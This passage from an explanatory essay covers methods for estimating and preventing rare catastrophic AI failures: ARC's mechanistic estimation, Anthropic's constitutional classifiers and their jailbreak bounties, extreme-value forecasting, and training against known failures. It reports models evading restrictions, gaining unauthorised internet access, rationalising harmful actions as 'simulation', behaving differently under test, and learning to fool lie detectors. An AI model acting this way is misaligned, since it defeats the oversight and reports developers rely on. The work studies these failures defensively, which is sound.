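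The method outperformed sampling and the other baselines down to a probability of about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. That is a striking result for so little computing, but a developer who wanted a 95% chance of no failures in a billion uses would need a far lower failure rate, one in twenty billion.

### Training on the estimate

Wu and colleagues also tried training on their estimate. They trained a "student" network, eight neurons wide, to imitate a random "teacher" network 16 neurons wide. Ordinary training measures the student's error on sampled inputs. The mechanistic version calculated the average error from the weights of both networks and adjusted the student to lower it.

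The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest this may be because their method is reliable only for random networks, and the student stopped being random as it learned. The experiment shows that training on a calculated estimate is possible. The main reason to train this way is to remove rare failures, but the experiment had none to remove, so it did not test that use.

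ARC hopes this kind of training would make a model avoid rare, very harmful events that ordinary training never samples, though the model's ordinary performance might get somewhat worse. It thinks this would matter most if such an event later became more common through a distribution shift. It also expects that if anyone could produce good mechanistic estimates for the most advanced models, those estimates would reveal deceptive alignment during training.

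### A trained network with 432 parameters

Failure rates are much harder to calculate for trained networks. The random-network method works because departures from a bell curve are small and mostly involve only a few neurons at a time. Training can make a particular combination of many neurons important, and the method would leave it out. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the starting case because every network begins with random weights. The missing step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

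ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, gives an idea of the distance still to cover. One family of these networks reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second largest. ARC has studied three of them closely:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC could calculate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | The error rate, with far less computing than sampling |
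| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | The accuracy, about as efficiently as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the possible inputs into a few regions and checked the network's behaviour in each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this is impractical for the largest of the three networks. For that network, ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others calculate the largest number excluding one entry. Most of the remaining neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and the small errors in each approximation add up.

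ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this 432-parameter network, or on most of the other larger ones in the collection, "a major research breakthrough." Matching sampling on this network would still be much easier than finding a one-in-a-billion failure in a model with trillions of parameters. The network is wrong on about one list in 21, so a few hundred samples already give a fair estimate of its accuracy.

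Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. He says good small examples would be a big step forward, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### The public estimation challenge

Even for random networks, the existing methods fail as depth increases. After the May paper, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition to find better ones. Contestants submit a program that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average outputs using a fixed amount of compute. The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide with eight hidden layers, a size at which ARC's method had begun to perform worse than sampling. The later rounds have a total prize pool of at least $100,000.

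Those rounds use deeper networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, Phase 1 had networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and Phase 2 has networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep. In both phases, the compute budget would cover the matrix multiplications for about 65,000 random inputs, so a better method has to beat sampling with roughly that many inputs. Submissions for Phase 2 close on 17 October 2026.

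Contestants may use sampling if it works better, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid it. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding of the problem, with a preference for mechanistic methods. If sampling or a hybrid method kept winning on deep networks, that would be evidence against ARC's expectation in the simplest setting ARC has.

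### Correlations in real inputs

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. In May 2025 he published a series of posts about the obstacles to ARC's plans, and ARC features the series on its own blog. The token experiments had just shown that ARC's methods did worse than importance sampling, and he doubted that low-probability estimation would work at all. The random-network paper, which came out a year later, weakens that doubt a little, but it doesn't deal with his other objections, which concern real inputs, red teams and hidden triggers.

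One of them is that multiplying probabilities requires knowing how real inputs behave. Matolcsi imagines a model that turns dangerous if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, all at once. Suppose that each property turns up twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, the chance of all three together is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

But untrue prompts may well be unkind more often than others. If one in a hundred untrue prompts is also unnecessary, and one in a hundred of those is also unkind, the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸, 2,500 times higher. The 10,000 samples would almost certainly look the same with or without this correlation. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the network might not reveal it.

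According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that an estimate doesn't need information that the model lacks. If the model's weights reflect the correlation, analyzing them should reveal it, and otherwise developers don't need to account for it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but points out that it means developers give up on predicting ordinary accidents, since a model usually contains no information about how often users will happen to trigger its strangest failures.

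Winer has since given a different answer. He thinks developers can safely learn about the inputs by sampling, because nobody has optimised the world's prompts to look safe. Training may have optimised the model to look safe, so only the model needs mechanistic analysis. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. Developers estimate the average from samples, then calculate the model's expected output for that curve. This is more accurate than running the same samples through the model.

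His example works because the developers already know the shape of the distribution. In Matolcsi's example, they don't know how rare properties combine, and a modest sample gives them almost no information about that. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data, although he now sees that work as a series of well-defined technical questions.

### Proposing a distribution and training against it

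Developers could instead try to lower the estimate without claiming that it is the real violation rate. Matolcsi thinks this is promising, especially with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind, because it might remove failures too rare for a red team to find. The inputs would then come from the red team, which raises other difficulties.

He doubts that a red team could come up with useful distributions. It is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic. It seems even harder to predict that the model might fail somewhere in that distribution without being able to name an input that would cause the failure. ARC's idea of treating the red team as a process that generates inputs partly answers this doubt. For example, an AI system that rewrites ordinary prompts already defines a distribution. This makes distributions easy to produce, but an estimate will include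 a failure only if the process had some chance of generating an input that causes it.

Matolcsi also worries that training will exploit errors in the estimate. A model can lower its estimated violation rate by becoming safer, or by failing in ways that the method underestimates. As with the repeated bit, if a lethal plan depended on two layers calculating the same 30 hidden bits, a layer-by-layer method would estimate a rate near one in a billion for something that always happened, and training would do little to change it. ARC's plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure, and ARC means to get one by following the training process. Nobody has yet built such an estimator for a trained network of any useful size.

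### Triggers with almost no probability

The RSA-2048 trigger is hard for this approach too. Any distribution that developers can sample from would give the two prime factors almost no probability. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would then be so close to zero that, as Matolcsi argues, other errors would hide its effect on training.

ARC accepts that distributions anyone can sample from are not enough. In a footnote to its 2025 post, it asks for a way of describing distributions that also covers those nobody can sample from, much like the descriptions in relaxed adversarial training. The estimate would have to work on such a description, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for how to do this.

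ARC also hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If a deceptive model expects a particular signal to arrive one day, the estimate should account for that expectation. Matolcsi says he tried for a year to understand what ARC meant by what a model or its training "knows", and still couldn't explain it. He argues that if it means the probability a scheming model gives to its signal while planning, developers need to extract a belief that the model is hiding. That is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, and passing distributions through layers doesn't obviously help with it.

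In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, Christiano divides the plan into two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He describes the approach as a backup in case more conventional methods break down. He thinks there is a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

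## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: running the checker at deployment

ARC wants to train failures out of a model partly because it assumes that checking every output after release would cost too much. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does check live outputs, using constitutional classifiers that look for content that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first practical version, in January 2025, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a new version added about 1%.

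Like Redwood's injury filter, the classifiers block text and leave the model unchanged. Anthropic built them mainly to stop hostile users from getting help from a compliant model, whereas ARC worries more about the model's own aims.

### From written rules to a classifier

The catastrophe specification here is a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that describes forbidden and permitted content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. (This is a different document from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude.) The permitted categories, such as high-school chemistry, keep the classifiers from flagging everything that mentions a chemical.

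As *Constitutional Classifiers* explains, Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers as follows:

1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
3. Automatic tools vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
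4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text collected from contractors.
5. It fine-tunes one language model on this data to screen users' requests and another to screen the answers.

Redwood paid people to label its training examples. Anthropic instead labels each example by the category a language model was asked to write it for, so it can produce new training data quickly. The classifiers therefore learn the model's interpretation of the rules, including any mistakes.

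The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the answer has tokens t₁ to t_T, and y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the training loss is

λ × L_next + Σ L(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T.

L penalizes a wrong prediction about harm at each position. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, weighted by λ. When the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. In a check of 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of cases the user would have seen harmful information before the cutoff.

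### Tests by paid attackers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and gave participants two months to find one. Anthropic estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. About 8% included such answers to more than six.

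The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is especially strong for a catastrophe specification, where a single forbidden answer is a violation.

Anthropic's reason for the goal is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. It illustrates this with a process of 50 independent steps. With an unguarded model, the person completes each step with probability 0.95. With the answers that the most successful attacker obtained, the probability is about 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then lower by a factor of

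(0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000.

Anthropic's own simulation gives a factor of about 100,000. Both figures assume that a user who fails a step can't ask again and recover, which Anthropic acknowledges is unrealistic. The argument also doesn't apply to the engineering assistant, where one lethal plan may be enough.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. The improved version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 automatically generated attacks aimed at chemical-weapons information, and the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

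A 95% reduction is large, but still far from "never". If one use in a million is an attack like those in the test, a billion uses would include a thousand attacks. About 860 of these would succeed without the classifiers and 44 with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week-long challenge with eight questions. It reported the results in an update to its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people (1.2%) did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

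The challenge was easier than a real attack because a grading program immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. The result still shows that the earlier clean test established little. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there is about a 28% chance that they find none in 4,700 hours.

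### A cheap check before a costly one

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), saves most of the computation by giving nearly all traffic only a check that requires very little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a quick test rejected most candidates and a slower one examined the rest.

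Anthropic first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads an answer together with the request. This made answers easier to judge but took 50% more compute. The researchers then added a smaller classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and reads every exchange first. The larger classifier reads only the roughly 10% of exchanges that the smaller one flags. Together, they use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute per exchange that the larger classifier would use if it read everything.

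The final system uses an even cheaper first check:

1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations, scores every exchange as the model writes. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing. In an example based on open models, it takes about 20,000 times less computing per token than a small separate classifier.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, reads the exchange.
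3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more accurate than either alone.

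Anthropic compared four designs. A "serious vulnerability" here is an attack that gets more than five of the eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
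| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Anthropic's reported 87% fall in refusals is relative to the January 2025 rate of 0.38%. The fall is about a third relative to the first design in the table, which refused 0.073%.

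No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. None had found a fully universal one for the third design either, but expert attackers outside the bounty programme later did so with substantial effort.

### How far this answers the cost argument

If a quick first check escalated 5.5% of plans, the hour-long checks in the earlier example would take about 6,300 machine-years for a billion plans instead of more than 110,000. To reduce that to the eleven machine-years a developer might use during training, the first check could escalate no more than one plan in 10,000. Those escalated plans would have to include almost every lethal one, because the slow checker doesn't run on plans that the first check lets through.

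Requests about nerve agents or pathogens are easier to catch with a check that uses little compute, because their subject matter is recognizable. A lethal bridge design may look like any other bridge design. A probe might still detect the danger if the model has represented it internally, but the developers would need labelled examples to train the probe. FAR.AI's lie detectors raised many more false alarms when their training examples came from the wrong source.

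Developers could instead train a fast classifier to imitate the slow checker. That moves the original problem to the classifier, which may fail on inputs too rare to appear in its training data. Anthropic has shown that constant checking is practical when a fast classifier can learn the specification, but ARC's assumption remains plausible when judging a single plan requires an investigation.

### Filtering compared with training the model

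Anthropic also measured how much each defence contributed, using a random tenth of the queries from the attacks on its prototype:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Training the model to refuse | 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Only 16% succeeded without any defence, probably because many of the queries no longer asked for anything very harmful. The small effect of refusal training also reflects how Anthropic trained one model in 2024, so it doesn't show the limit of what adversarial training can do.

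Filtering has an advantage that these figures don't measure. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, some models whose training depended on a lie detector learned to tell lies that the detector missed. A model that never trains on a classifier's verdicts doesn't learn from them how to evade it, so the classifier remains a more independent check on the model.

This method doesn't make the model itself safer, so if someone steals its weights and runs it without the classifiers, all the original risk returns. Anthropic also lets some users work without these restrictions after vetting their organizations and security practices. A deceptively aligned model would keep its aims however well the classifiers worked. Anthropic suggests that new rules could extend the method to misaligned models, but its tests covered only people seeking forbidden information.

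### Changing the rules after release

A developer can revise a classifier's rules without retraining the main model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The system passed blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. A probe is less portable than a list of rules because it reads the activations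 of one particular model, so a new model would need a new probe.

Anthropic can also tighten the rules quickly. One jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. The company also apologized for a safeguard on AI development work that was not visible to users, who can't report false alarms they don't know about.

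### Which errors the developer can count

Live traffic makes false alarms easy to measure. Suppose one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce about 500 refusals, of which at most about one is correct. Staff can read a sample of the refusals and see which rules cause false alarms. An attempt the classifier missed would be among the other 999,500 exchanges, which staff have no particular reason to read.

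A second checker can catch some of what the first one misses. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two checkers, so they leave out anything that both missed. The method may work against hostile users, but it relies on the model to report on its own conversations, and a deceptive model could report that everything was fine.

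Attacks by outsiders give another estimate. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports universal jailbreaks equal in number to about 30% of the attempts on Grok 4.5 and 17% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the success rate on those last two models below 0.2%, but only for attacks of this kind. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". It tested complete systems, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of training.

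Anthropic has since built an automated attacker for its biological-weapons classifiers, aiming to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as met in October 2026, by the company's own assessment. A tool like this can test each new classifier before release, but the number of failures that neither it nor the bounty participants could find remains unknown.

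### Harm in many steps, and actions with no fallback

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may miss a harmful project divided among many exchanges. RAND (2026), a research organization, argues that defence against biological weapons needs systems that can recognize a warning sign in events that look harmless individually. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test, for business customers, of monitoring that looks for patterns across requests. The customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). This review could stop a long operation partway through, but it may come too late to prevent the harmful step.

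Blocking also needs a safe fallback, which a chat usually has. Anthropic lets users choose whether a flagged request goes to a weaker model or pauses the conversation. Neither option would help a model that is landing an aircraft, but developers could still use the classifiers while training such a model, to find forbidden actions and train the model against them. Anthropic lists two related steps as future work: feeding the classifiers' signals into how a model generates answers, and training models to resist attempts to disguise harmful content.

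## Large deployed models: failures left after training and missed by tests

Besides filtering their large models' output, companies train the models directly to follow written rules, which is closer to what ARC has in mind. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on training models against covert action, which roughly means hiding what they are doing from the people they work for. The models acted covertly less often after training, but rare serious failures remained, and the models' awareness of being tested affected the measured rates.

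A developer can measure how often a model violates the catastrophe specification, but if the model recognises the test, that rate may not hold when it believes its actions are real.

### Scoring prompts that have not failed yet

A standard test runs each prompt once and records whether the model failed. If a thousand prompts all pass, the developer can't tell a prompt that would never cause a failure from one that would cause one in fifty attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses these differences in failure rate between prompts to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

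Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they calculate, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The violation rate is the average of p over all deployment prompts.

Running a prompt millions of times to measure a tiny p would take a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating how likely the model was to give one exact answer, such as a particular sentence on how to make a poisonous gas. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives p after a single pass through the model, but this p leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

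The method then turns each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. According to the statistical theory of extremes, the highest values in a large sample tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

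Write Q(n) for the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Its probability is 1/n, so −ln n = a × Q(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

(The paper prints this last formula with the wrong sign on b.) The forecast for the worst of n prompts is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The researchers found a and b by fitting a line through the ten highest scores in the test.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests the engineering assistant on 1,000 prompts and sees no lethal plan. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. The scores at those two points are −2.91 and −2.22. A line through them has a ≈ −3.32 and b ≈ −14.28, though a real fit would use ten points. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.51, so

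Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 14.28) / (−3.32) ≈ −0.83,

and exp(−exp(0.83)) ≈ 0.1. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a lethal plan about one time in ten.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
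| 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts that determine the line. If the one-in-100 prompt had a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100 million, the line would rise more slowly and predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails only about once in 360 attempts.

A developer who must avoid even one violation also cares about prompts that are individually unlikely to cause one. If each of n prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

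1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the overall risk could be high even though no single prompt was dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, the researchers had a Claude model write prompts asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100,000 for each. They treated between 100 and 1,000 prompts as the test and forecast the results for much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test. The typical errors, converted from averages on a logarithmic scale, were:

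| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Forecasts for the worst prompt varied more in accuracy than the average suggests. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have been very far off. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This advantage is important because a low forecast might lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

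In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, so they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested for behaviour that nobody had asked for. Claude wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the model under test answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst instructions was off by an average of 5 percentage points. This rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad option, which is the case where a developer needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it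 does when free to act.

The experiments extended the line by at most a factor of about a thousand. Jones and colleagues think it could be extended to billions of prompts, because that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses extends it by a factor of a million, and they had no ground truth for checking a forecast that far out.

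### The same prompts, only more of them

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which was true in these experiments because the same model wrote both sets. The 3/n bound also relies on this assumption, but the method further assumes that the scores follow a straight line. That extra assumption makes it possible to forecast deployment failures even when the test set contains none.

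If the prompt distribution shifts after release, a developer could partly account for this by measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the line. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest probability measured so far as a warning, and the line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

A hidden trigger would make the forecast fail even if the distribution never changed. Suppose the assistant proposes a lethal plan only when it sees one secret phrase. Prompts without the phrase might all have negligible elicitation probabilities, and the ten highest scores among them would not help predict what happens when the phrase appears. The researchers acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show how the extreme prompts behave.

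### Failures that appeared over long tasks

Real use can also differ from tests in how long a task lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. When employees used it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it and sometimes succeeded, whereas earlier models tended to stop and report back.

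Tests miss some failures partly because they are shorter than real tasks. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a boundary at each step, a 20-step test will catch a crossing about 0.2% of the time, but a 5,000-step task will include at least one about 39% of the time. The risk is higher if the model keeps trying to get past a restriction, because it can use what it learned from a failed attempt in the next one.

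Long tasks are also harder for the checker. OpenAI observed that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. C would therefore have to take the full record of the task as input, as in Christiano's 2016 model.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which it had done poorly before, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In several weeks of renewed internal use, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

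This evidence covers situations where the model had already failed and a limited period of employee use. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions either involved, so outsiders can't calculate even a rough upper bound on the violation rate.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should release models gradually and learn from what goes wrong. Gradual release suits Christiano's low-stakes setting, but it works for catastrophes only if early users can't give the model an opportunity to cause one. A few employees could safely test the assistant by asking for bridge designs as long as nobody built the bridges, but their requests would be a poor sample of those it gets after release.

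### When a model thinks it is in a test

Anthropic found a different gap in its testing after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

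Anthropic's searches for such cases also show how much a violation rate depends on the distribution. In about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing, the company found four incidents, made up of seven runs, and nothing else as serious. That is a rate of about one run in 70 million. Six of those runs had turned up in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which the company believed the models could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 24,000. In a new exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour concerned Anthropic most, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

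Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30% of cases. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

Test awareness can bias a measured rate in either direction. Suppose a model takes a share s of its tests for tests. If it violates the specification at rate r₁ when it thinks it is being tested and r₂ when it thinks the situation is real, the measured rate is

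s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂.

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test might have r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of its tests (s = 90%), developers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in real situations that it recognises as real. A deceptively aligned model would be an extreme case. A model that is careless in tests because it thinks nothing is at stake might instead have r₁ = 30% and r₂ = 0. With the same s, developers would measure a rate of 27%.

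The second model is less safe than r₂ suggests, because it can also mistake a real situation for a test. If that happened in one use in 10,000, the violation rate in deployment would be 3 in 100,000, or about 30,000 violations in a billion uses. In the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation despite clear evidence otherwise. It stopped only when researchers re-ran parts of the transcript with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

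Developers can't reliably measure s by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic at first largely accepted the reasoning in these incidents and concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards the conclusion that let them continue. Editing the Mythos 5 transcript to make the simulation less plausible made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. Anthropic considers building tests that accurately represent how a model behaves in use an open research problem.

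### Training against ten known failures

When developers have a good test for a failure, AI systems can now help train it away. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and complying with jailbreaks (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

Five copies of Claude worked on each problem, sharing their results. Each would propose a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes on a single processor and send the trained model to a separate evaluator. On each of three to five benchmarks (standard tests), the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

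(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

It took the geometric mean of these figures, so a method got no credit if even one benchmark did not improve. Claude could not see the test questions, and one benchmark for each problem was hidden from it entirely.

For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually did well in conversations run by Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents situations to draw out bad behaviour in another. Training against only one benchmark did not generalise, so developers whose red teams use only one style of attack may have the same problem.

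Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, so the comparison isn't equal.

If a model deceived people in 40% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap would still leave it deceiving them in 6%, or 60,000 cases in a million. The study also selected for common failures, because a model qualified only if it scored below 0.9 out of 1 on every benchmark for that problem. The benchmarks contained about 200 examples on average, so even a perfect score would only support an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate.

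The method works only on known failures, because without a benchmark the automated researchers have no score to improve. This excludes the failures that developers fear most. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be new in the most capable models, while others may have looked too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. Failures that appear only after days of work might have tests, but measuring them would take many long runs, and the method relies on trying hundreds of ideas quickly.

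An experiment on a larger model came closer to ordinary industry practice. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 selected the data by how it affected scores on the same kind of audit, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in situations the auditor would not generate.

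### Safety cases for training runs

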